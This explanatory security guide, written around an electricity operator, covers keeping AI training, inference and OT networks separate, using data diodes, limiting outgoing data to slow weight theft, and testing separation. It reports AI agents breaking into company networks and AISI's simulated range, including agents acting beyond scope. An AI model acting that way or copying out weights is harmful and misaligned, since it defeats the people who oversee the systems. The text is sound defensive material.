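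A model doesn't have to run on the level it supports. If the fault detector's servers were on level 3, new models, accelerator drivers and administrators' logins would have to cross into the OT network. It is safer to leave the servers outside and send them the measurements. The operator therefore puts the inference cluster in its own zone on level 4, separate from the office network and the training cluster. The standalone server that runs the second copies of two models is also outside the OT network.

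The results still have to reach the control room, so the operator puts the alarms on a separate screen there, connected only to the inference zone. CISA suggests using the existing control screens so that staff can monitor everything together, but that would need a connection from the inference zone into level 3. With the separate screen, staff have one more display to watch and must manually enter into the control system anything they want to use there.

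### Sending data out without a way back in

CISA and its partners recommend that the OT network push data out to the AI system, so that the AI system has no standing access to the network. If the fault detector instead fetched its measurements from the historian, an intruder on the model server would have a password and a connection into the OT network.

The operator runs a program on level 3 that selects the measurements and sends them to a copy of the historian in the buffer zone. The models read only that copy. A firewall blocks connections from the buffer zone to level 3, but an attacker might find a flaw in the firewall or steal its administrator's password.

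A data diode removes this risk by physically preventing data from travelling back. A common type uses an optical fibre with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no password or software setting can make the receiver transmit.

The sender also never learns whether its data arrived. Ordinary network connections depend on confirmations, so a diode needs special software at both ends. Suppose the operator sends one batch of measurements a second, and one batch in 10,000 gets lost. The operator would lose about nine of the day's 86,400 batches. If it sent every batch twice and the losses were independent, it would lose both copies of a batch only about once in three years. In practice a fault often destroys several messages in a row, so the operator sends the second copy a few seconds later. It also numbers the batches so the receiver can raise an alarm when one is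 missing.

A diode doesn't check whether the measurements are true or keep them secret after they leave the OT network. CISA warns that collecting operational data in one place can help attackers plan more precisely targeted damage. A trained model can also retain information about readings that would otherwise be useful to an intruder only briefly. The operator therefore sends out only the values its models need and keeps network diagrams and controller settings, which stay useful to an attacker for years, inside the OT network.

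Staff still need access to repair the program that sends the measurements. The agencies want new remote connections for AI to go through the company's existing buffer zone or jump host (also called a bastion host). Some OT products now contain AI that may need an internet connection, so a buyer should ask whether the product works without one and whether staff can switch the AI off.

CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with the FBI and three US government departments, describes a jump host as the only remote entrance to the operational technology network, with multi-factor login and continuous monitoring. A one-way data diode protects the measurement path, but an intruder who takes over the jump host can still get into the network, so the operator keeps the host switched off except during approved maintenance.

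The same guidance advises companies not to connect their office and OT identity systems directly, because intruders such as Volt Typhoon have copied credentials from office directories. It follows that the operator needs a third directory used only for OT, where the operator's four AI administrators have no accounts.

Each OT zone should also be able to perform its critical functions when staff disconnect it from other networks. The operator's control room therefore has its own login system, name server and clock, none of which depends on either AI cluster.

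Some zero-trust measures from office networks don't suit operational technology (OT). Old controllers may not support individual logins, and encryption can delay messages or stop them when a certificate expires. Inside control networks, CISA generally prioritizes signing messages over encrypting them, because a signature shows who sent a command and whether anyone changed it. Controllers can still read a signed message after its certificate expires. Engineers also need working emergency access, because a login rule that locks them out during a fault could endanger people.

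### Human control and conventional fallbacks

CISA and its partners recommend limiting how far AI can actively control operational technology (OT) without a person involved. They also say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. At the electricity operator, no model has a connection it could use to send a command. An engineer reads the alarm, checks the equipment and operates any switch through the ordinary control system.

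This check works only if people have time to examine the alarms. Suppose the fault detector produces a result for each of 200 substations every hour, or 33,600 results a week, and 20 of them concern real faults. If it catches 19 of those faults and wrongly flags 1 percent of the healthy cases, staff get 336 false alarms a week, and only about one alarm in 19 is real. If it wrongly flags 0.1 percent, they get 34 false alarms, and more than one alarm in three is real. At the 1 percent rate, engineers might soon start dismissing alarms without looking.

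If the operator later wanted a model in a substation to adjust the voltage every five seconds, people couldn't approve each change. The agencies suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to decide when a person must step in. Engineers could approve a safe voltage range in advance, similar to the 2 percent limit on the continuously learning forecast correction. A conventional controller would enforce the range and alert the control room.

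The model would then be inside the OT network, and every new version would need to pass OT's change procedure as well as the normal promotion process. CISA describes a procedure with engineering, safety and operational reviews, plus a full backup before and after each change. Weekly retraining would be hard to fit into this procedure, so a substation model should probably change only a few times a year.

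Any process that uses AI also needs a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation. CISA advises companies to set thresholds for switching back, such as a minimum level of performance. The operator chooses these:

| Model | When staff stop relying on it | What they use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Demand forecast | It differs from a conventional forecast by more than 5 percent for two hours | The conventional forecast, based on temperature and past demand |
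| Fault detector | It misses a test fault or gets no measurements for five minutes | Fixed alarm limits and inspections |
| Assistant | It gives a wrong answer to any of ten daily test questions about procedures | Printed procedures and the maintenance database |

The protective relays on level 1 disconnect faulty equipment whether or not the AI is working. The conventional forecast runs all the time on a small server on level 3. If it ran in the inference cluster, one failure there could stop both forecasts.

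The 5 percent threshold is a compromise. A poisoned model whose forecasts run 3 percent low might never reach it, but a 2 percent threshold would often reject a sound forecast, because two good methods can easily differ by that much. Staff therefore also look for small differences that recur at the same time of day.

The agencies warn that people who rely on AI can lose the skills they need when it fails. The operator runs one shift a month without the models. Five control room crews take turns, so each practises a little more than twice a year.

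### Security Level 5

A corrupted model is worse for the electricity operator than a stolen one. The developer of a leading AI model may have more to fear from theft, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without paying to train it.

In 2024, researchers at RAND defined five security levels for companies that develop AI models. These are unrelated to the four levels in IEC 62443. Level 5 is for protection against the most capable states. Current best practice doesn't reach it, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page by the non-profit SL5 Task Force, which is writing a standard for that level.

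Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote the group's first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 people who have expertise years ahead of public knowledge, a budget of up to $1 billion and several years to work. The draft covers only measures that take a long time to prepare, such as special buildings and chips. The group wants developers who have these measures in place to be able to reach level 5 within six months of deciding to.

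All the protected work takes place on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to any outside network. The network can cover several sites joined by encrypted links. Each link has at least two encryption devices in a row, made by different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's product doesn't expose the traffic.

This network contains weight enclaves, which are smaller isolated networks for the weights and every system that needs direct access to them. Each enclave occupies a single site. Nobody may write and run code interactively in an enclave. Every program must first pass tests and receive a signature, which the accelerators check before running the program. Researchers and AI models that do research can experiment more freely in the outer network, but their programs run in confined machines without access to the weights.

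Training and inference can share one enclave, because its boundary surrounds the weights and both activities need them. This makes sense if theft is the main concern, but it doesn't remove the dangers of a shared control plane. Thiergart and colleagues allow several enclaves, so a developer could build one for training and another for inference. Enclaves can't connect directly to each other over a network, so staff would have to carry new weights between them on encrypted disks.

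CISA warns that people can bridge air gaps and that removable media are an important way into isolated systems. The SL5 draft depends on such media for large transfers. A courier who moves a 1-terabyte disk in an hour averages 2.2 gigabits a second, far more than the slow network link described below. The draft therefore requires encryption and physical safeguards for the disks. Two authorised people must always be present in the protected rooms, and two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights.

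### A limit on outgoing data

A large model's weights take up far more space than the text it writes. Thiergart and colleagues use this difference: hardware at the enclave's boundary limits how much data can leave each second. Even an intruder who controls every administrator account inside can't exceed this limit. Anthropic already limits outgoing data to protect its weights, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

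The draft leaves the exact limit open. Suppose it is 1 megabit a second and the weights take up 1 terabyte, which is 8 × 10¹² bits. Copying them out takes

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 8,000,000 seconds,

or about 93 days. A stream of 100 tokens a second, at four bytes per token, needs 3,200 bits a second, so the same link can carry about 312 text streams. Sending a number for each token instead of its letters takes about 17 bits, a figure that Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, treat as an upper bound. The link could then carry 588 streams.

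The 93 days assume that a thief copies the weights at full size. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, report that weights can be made at least 16 times smaller with little loss of quality, which would reduce the time to about six days. A lower limit restores the delay but leaves less room for users:

| Outgoing limit | Time for 1 TB of weights | Time at one-sixteenth of the size | Ordinary text streams |
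|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 14 hours | 3,125 |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 6 days | 312 |
| 62.5 kilobits a second | 4 years | 93 days | 19 |

Compressing the model's answers makes a lower limit easier to accept. Rinberg and colleagues asked a model to rewrite its answers briefly and then compressed the result using a language model, which reduced the text to about 3 percent of its original size. With that compression, 300 streams would fit within 30 kilobits a second. At that speed, copying out the full terabyte would take more than eight years, and the smaller version would take about six months. The method requires extra computation at both ends, and users get a shortened answer instead of the original.

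Everything else that leaves the enclave also counts towards the limit. If 100 servers each sent 10 kilobits of logs a second to an outside log store, they would fill the 1-megabit link. Monitoring systems therefore have to analyse most logs inside the enclave and send out only alerts.

A second enclave with the same weights gives a thief another link for sending them out. Someone who controlled ten enclaves, each with its own 1-megabit limit, could send a tenth of the weights from each and finish in about nine days. A developer should therefore set a single limit on the combined output of all copies of a model.

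The method also works only for large models. Copying out the operator's 140 GB assistant over a 1-megabit link would take 13 days, but copying out a 1 GB fault detector would take just over two hours. The limit doesn't stop poisoned data or malicious instructions from coming in. Thiergart and colleagues want staff to hold all outside data in a separate area until it passes screening, but they acknowledge that current screening can't reliably stop a sophisticated attacker.

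### A data centre only for inference

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) also aims for level 5, but for facilities that only run trained models. Researchers don't need to test new code there, and no training jobs need new data or software packages from outside. Designers can therefore remove every feature that inference doesn't need, instead of adding protections to a general-purpose data centre.

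RAND proposes dividing such a facility into strict partitions that communicate through data diodes and formally verified protocols. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design meets its specification. This can rule out whole classes of error that tests might miss, but it can't show that the specification is right, so a verified system will still let a harmful message through if the specification allows it.

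A facility that answers questions needs data to travel both ways, so a single diode isn't enough. A designer can use one diode for incoming questions and another for outgoing answers. An intruder who takes over the machine that sends answers can't receive commands through the same link, though commands could still arrive hidden in questions. The intruder could also send out weights disguised as answers, so the outgoing link still needs a limit on its data rate.

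*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) illustrates how much convenience such a design sacrifices. Comer and Young started from the losses that an AI data centre must prevent, then removed unnecessary steps and features. They chose an intermittently available system for users who can tolerate delays, with fixed software, no networking, restricted deliveries and very few people on site. They concluded that adding controls to general-purpose systems has limited benefit.

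| | SL5 draft | RAND's design |
|---|---|---|
| Work inside | Training, inference and research | Inference only |
| Main barriers | Air gap, weight enclaves and a limit on outgoing data | Partitions, data diodes and verified protocols |
| Software | Can change after testing and signing | Fixed |
| Readiness | Needs better security features than current accelerators have | RAND considers existing technology sufficient |

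RAND's design separates training from live models by keeping it out of the inference facility. The company still has to protect the weights wherever it trains them, since a thief could copy them there instead. It also has to get each new model safely into a facility that accepts few deliveries, which makes weekly updates difficult.

### What the protection costs

RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make its facilities unsuitable for general use. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and trial projects. Fixed software also makes flaws found after construction harder to repair, so the facility depends heavily on the original design being right.

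Thiergart and colleagues list more unsolved problems. Training one model across several sites may be impossible if staff have to carry large updates between them on disks. They don't know whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand attacks by the most capable states, or whether private companies can vet their employees well enough without government help. They also acknowledge that suitable accelerators may not arrive in time. Memory protection on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, depends partly on the server's main processor, and makers of commercial chips exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist.

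Neither design can support an ordinary public chatbot. The SL5 network has no publicly accessible systems and serves developers who use their most capable models internally, especially for AI research. A company could run less valuable models on a separate public service, but it would lose income if customers wanted the protected ones.

Most of this would be a poor use of money for the electricity operator. Its small models could be copied out within hours despite a limit on outgoing data, and an assistant that is only available intermittently would be of little use in a control room. The operator needs the data diode and the conventional fallbacks far more than rooms shielded against radio signals.

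A developer that expects to need level 5 later has to start before the danger is urgent. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy research institute IAPS, advises that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it to a finished data centre, and that some features can't be postponed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that the most widely used standards weren't designed for AI training, so following one of them may not be enough. The developer can postpone the strictest working rules, but it has to choose the site, the shielding and the accelerators years in advance.

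## Testing that the separation holds

The electricity operator has decided which connections between training, inference and administration may exist, and now needs a reviewer to check whether the machines follow that design. The four administrators who built the system would tend to check only what they remembered to build, so the operator brings in someone from outside the team.

The reviewer tests the separation in four ways. A program searches the actual permissions and network rules for forbidden paths, and a test team uses real credentials to try to break out of the training environment. Staff also switch off the control planes to see how long inference keeps running, and rebuild one environment without using the others.

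### Searching for a path

The operator's engineers drew their dependency map from what they knew, so the reviewer redraws it from exported settings: both clusters' access rules, the members of every directory group, the permissions on shared stores, and the firewall and switch rules. A program then searches the new map for paths from training to inference or administration, and repeats the search starting from inference.

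Ready-made tools can do part of this. BloodHound, which began as an open-source project, finds such paths in Active Directory. The Stack reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) has pointed companies towards it.

Permissions and network rules have to be mapped together. Suppose researchers know the password to a live database, but a firewall blocks their machines. A test server can connect through the firewall but doesn't have the password. Someone who checks permissions and routes separately may find both acceptable, yet a researcher who can log in to the test server can use the password from there to get into the database.

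The operator passes if every path, however many steps it takes, goes through an approved crossing, such as the model registry or the exchange store, and fails otherwise. The program has to run at noon and again at midnight because eight servers change sides in between.

In a typical failure, the switches that keep the BMC networks apart accept logins from the company's ordinary identity provider, so an intruder who controls that provider can reconnect the networks. The access rules of the two clusters would not show this.

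If the program finds no forbidden permissions, it may only have missed some settings. The reviewer therefore adds a forbidden but harmless permission without telling the administrators, and the program must find it. The program still can't detect unknown software flaws or identify devices that don't enforce their own rules.

### A test team inside training

The test team looks for those flaws from a position an intruder could plausibly reach. According to NCSC figures in ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*, 88 percent of incidents at large organisations began through one of four routes, including misuse of valid accounts. The team therefore gets a working researcher's account with all the files and permissions that person has accumulated, which a new account would lack.

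In the second week the team also gets root on one training server, and in the third it gets a training administrator's account. Adding access in stages shows which credential lets the team cross into another control plane.

The team tries to read a marker file in the inference secret store, log in to the second directory and start a harmless program on an inference server. It also submits a fault-detection model that ignores one substation. The reviewer withholds final approval so that the model can't go live even if it passes quarantine.

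To pass, the operator has to stop all of these attempts to cross, and its staff have to respond within an hour of the first. If nobody notices, an intruder can keep trying for months. The reviewer plants a few fake credentials, often called canary tokens, which give no access but set off an alarm when someone uses them.

The typical failure is a forgotten credential. In November 2026 the AI search company Perplexity investigated an AI agent that had tried and failed to breach its systems, and found that the agent had broken into two other companies. Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026) reports that at one company the agent found a customer's login token in the history of a code repository. Someone had deleted the token from the code, but it still worked and gave the agent administrator control of the customer's workspace. At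 the other company the agent logged in to an exposed management interface on a demonstration system and ran commands for 15 hours.

Companies often leave demonstration systems out of a test because they seem unimportant, and leave out identity providers and BMCs because a mistake could cause an outage. An intruder may attack any of these systems. The operator lets the team test the identity providers and BMCs during the monthly shift when the control room works without the models.

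### What 300 failed attempts show

A test program can also pick a program in training and a service in inference or administration at random, then try to connect to the service with that program's credentials. Suppose it does this 300 times and never succeeds.

If a share p of all possible attempts would work, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which equals 5 percent when p is 0.0099. After 300 straight failures, the reviewer can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that no more than about 1 percent of possible attempts would work. This upper bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts, so a bound of 0.1 percent requires about 3,000 attempts, all failing.

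The 400 programs in training and 250 services on the other side form 100,000 combinations, so even at 1 percent, nearly 1,000 of them could be open. If only one is open, 300 random attempts have a 0.3 percent chance of finding it.

A program making ten attempts a second can try all 100,000 combinations in under three hours, so there is little reason to sample direct connections. But allowing one intermediate stop at any of the 650 programs and services gives about 65 million chains, which would take 75 days to try at the same rate.

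Sampling is also a good check on the path search. The reviewer picks 300 combinations that the search marked as blocked and tries them on the real network. If any of them succeeds, the map is wrong. The sample should cover many machines, because 300 attempts from one pod reveal little about the other pods.

An attacker doesn't choose at random. Perplexity found 37 conclusions in which the agent had marked a line of attack as a dead end. According to Help Net Security, the agent returned to 19 of these in later tasks and used them as starting points for something new. An intruder who finds a password will likewise try it first where it is most likely to work. So even if the 1 percent bound on the share of successful attempts holds, an intruder might still find an open route within hours.

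### How strong an attacker to test against

If the test team is weaker than the intruders the operator will face, its failure to cross between planes is little evidence that the separation holds. Companies can no longer safely assume that only states and a few criminal groups would spend days working through a well-protected network, because of a result that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published in December 2026.

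AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The network resembles the operator's design in several ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes separate directory systems for office work, management and research, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and signed or encrypted internal traffic. SpecterOps helped build the network, and NCSC helped review its security architecture.

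Two OpenAI models broke in during every completed run, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports. They had to gain administrative control of the research systems by recovering the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. AISI hadn't planted a route for them to find. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the number of runs:

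| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

The sampling formula also works for successes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, so we can be 95 percent confident that it would succeed in at least 78 percent of runs on this network. This result doesn't give a success rate for any other network.

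The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI was watching for attacks or responding to them. A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off, and the systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.

A misconfigured router also gave the models more access than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but they could make their connections appear to come from inside the network. This let them contact the protected services and the domain controllers (the servers that run the directories) without first breaking into the outer machines.

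For segmented networks, the result mainly shows what happens after network separation has failed. Once the models could send traffic to the protected systems, separate directories and careful configuration didn't keep them out. The operator therefore shouldn't rely on its second directory to keep out intruders from the training plane, and has to block them at the network before they can contact it.

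The result is much weaker evidence about network boundaries, because the router error let the models bypass one. AISI also did not test a data diode or a network with no connection to the attacker. According to Mathur, it plans to strengthen the network isolation in the next version and to start models both outside and inside.

The router accepted connections it should have refused, even though specialists built the network and a national security agency helped review its design. The operator's reviewer should therefore read each boundary's rules and also send forged traffic to it.

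In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautions that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Even the fastest run took more than five hours, so an alert team might have had time to intervene. But Haigh also thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

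Industrial networks are vulnerable too. Earlier in 2026, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved AISI's simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

The operator should therefore test against an attacker at least as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. Haigh expects models that anyone can download to reach comparable abilities during 2027, and advises companies to treat risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. The operator's boundaries have to keep holding after that. Twenty runs at $168 each would cost $3,360. Public versions of these models may refuse the work, so the operator might need a specialist firm.

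An AI attacker could also damage the live system or leave the test, as the intruder at Hugging Face did. The voluntary *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) advises organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents to use AI for such attacks only where actions outside the agreed scope couldn't harm critical systems (quoted in The Vanguard USA, *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*). The operator lets people attack the live environments and gives AI agents an isolated copy with fake credentials.

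### Switching off the control planes

The operator has calculated how long inference should survive without its control plane, but a forgotten dependency could make the true figure much shorter. Staff test it during the monthly shift without the models, when a failure does no harm. They switch off one system at a time and restore it before moving on to the next:

| What staff switch off | Pass mark |
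|---|---|
| Training cluster's control plane | No effect on inference |
| Company's ordinary identity provider | No effect on inference |
| Model registry | Running models continue, and a restarted server loads its local copy |
| Inference cluster's control plane | All three models work for at least 4 hours and 48 minutes |
| Entire inference cluster | The standalone server keeps running the fault detector and demand forecast |

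These tests won't all fit in one shift, so staff spread them over several months. Each time, they feed recorded faults to the detector and ask the assistant questions with known answers. Without the recorded faults, a detector that has stopped receiving measurements may look healthy because it raises no alarms.

To check how long an inference server is guaranteed to last without the control plane, staff have to switch the control plane off just before the server's certificate is due for renewal. The servers' tokens have between five and six hours left at any time, while their certificates have between 4 hours 48 minutes and 24 hours. If staff start the test at a random moment, a given server's token will expire before its certificate about 96 times in 100, and the server will seem able to last more than five hours.

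Stopping a test early can also produce a false pass. A ten-minute test at OpenAI in December 2024 would have passed because the cached addresses still worked.

In a typical failure, a database still validates tokens through the API server, so the fault detector immediately loses its measurements. Staff correct the setting and repeat the test.

### Rebuilding from clean copies

Haigh also advises companies to make sure they can isolate and recover compromised systems while critical services continue. The reviewer tests recovery by announcing that an intruder entered the inference systems 20 days ago. Staff may use only backups from before that date, signed program packages, printed instructions and their hardware keys.

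They disconnect six of the ten training servers, wipe them, check their firmware and rebuild inference there. Three become control-plane servers, and the other three run one model each. The only outside connection leads to the backup system. Borrowing the servers' 24 accelerators for two days uses 1,152 accelerator-hours, which cost about 2,300 euros at the earlier price.

The operator passes if all three models complete their release tests within 24 hours and the rebuilt servers never try to contact training, the office network or the old inference cluster. The firewall records any such attempts, each of which reveals a missed dependency.

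Rebuilds often fail because of a circular dependency. For example, the key that decrypts the backup may exist only in the secret store, which may itself exist only in the backup. An installation script that fetches a package from the company's old registry also stops the rebuild. Staff should keep a copy of the decryption key in a safe and store every required package with the backups.

The reviewer can make the exercise harder by moving the imaginary break-in to 40 days ago. The backup system blocks deletions for only 30 days, so an intruder might already have destroyed the older copies. The operator keeps fault detectors for a year, but it would have to rebuild much of the rest from its code repositories. It may decide to pay for longer storage.

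Before staff return the servers to training, they replace the real credentials with fake ones and cut the connection to the backup system. AI agents can then attack the rebuilt copy but cannot reach the live models. The following year, staff rebuild the training environment instead.

### How separation decays

Passing a test shows only that the separation held on the day of the test. If the operator makes two temporary exceptions a month and forgets to remove one in ten, the system will have about five unintended openings after two years, even if there was a good reason for every exception.

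| Change | How it reconnects the environments | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary network rule | Staff open a route for a repair and forget it | A rule with no end date, or one that outlives its repair ticket |
| Copied credential | Someone gives a researcher's script an inference key | The same key in both secret stores, or a login from an unexpected address |
| New shared tool | One security scanner or AI agent serves both clusters | Machines on both sides contact the same new server |
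| Wider permissions | Someone gives a failing job administrator rights to get it working | Rights that the job hasn't used for 90 days |
| Change of job | An administrator becomes a shift leader and keeps the old accounts | One person can both request and approve an action |

Guo and Tomlinson recommend "verification by design", which means building testing, monitoring and compliance checks into a data centre from the earliest stages. The operator applies this by running the path search every night and comparing the result with the previous night's. By the following evening, any new path must have a named owner and an end date.

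The nightly search produces a list of weaknesses that would be valuable to an intruder, so only the reviewer and two analysts can see the results. The search program would also become a new shared tool if it could log in to both clusters. Each environment therefore exports its settings to the central log store, where the program reads them without holding credentials for either cluster.

The operator should check for copied keys without gathering the keys themselves in one place. Each environment computes a digest of every long random key and sends only the digests. Two matching digests reveal a copy. This method isn't safe for short passwords, which someone could guess from their digests. The operator also searches the full history of its code repositories, where a deleted key can survive for years.

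Staff repeat the control-plane tests twice a year. The break-in test and the rebuild take more work, so the operator does them once a year and after any change to a shared service.

### Controls an auditor can use

NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls for US federal systems, and private organisations use it too. The reviewer can use it to describe each finding in terms that another auditor will recognise. A companion document, SP 800-53B, sets three baselines of controls, for systems where a failure would cause low, moderate or high harm. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends that AI data centres start from the high baseline and record where accelerator and management networks need different controls.

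| What the auditor checks | SP 800-53 control | In the high baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Training and inference occupy separate domains | SC-32, System Partitioning | No |
| Only approved data crosses the boundary | AC-4, Information Flow Enforcement | Yes |
| Firewalls and gateways control the connections | SC-7, Boundary Protection | Yes |
| Administration is separate from ordinary use | SC-2, Separation of System and User Functionality | Yes |
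| Accounts have only the rights they need | AC-6, Least Privilege | Yes |
| Testers look for ways in | CA-8, Penetration Testing | Yes |
| Testers imitate a real attacker | CA-8(2), Red Team Exercises | No |
| Staff deliberately disrupt the system | CP-4(5), Self-Challenge | No |
| Staff restore the system completely | CP-4(4), Full Recovery and Reconstitution | No |
| Someone reviews and records every change | CM-3, Configuration Change Control | Yes |

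The high baseline leaves out several of the controls that matter most for separation. An operator could meet all of it without partitioning its system (SC-32), disrupting it on purpose (CP-4(5)) or rebuilding it in full (CP-4(4)). The operator therefore adds these three controls to its audit, along with CA-8(2), which covers red team exercises. For each control, the auditor should ask for the path search output, the test team's report or the measured times, because a written policy doesn't show that a boundary works.

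NIST is also preparing overlays, which adapt SP 800-53 to particular kinds of AI system. It published a concept paper in August 2025 and an outline in January 2026. The outline, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), covers two planned reports, IR 8605 on the general method and IR 8605A on predictive AI. IR 8605A would suit the operator's demand forecast and fault detector, while the assistant would come under a separate overlay for generative models.

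Auditors can't yet use NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The project page records a change of name on 20 October 2026 but lists no draft overlay. The closest finished equivalent is SP 800-234, the overlay for supercomputers, which auditors have to adapt to inference by hand.
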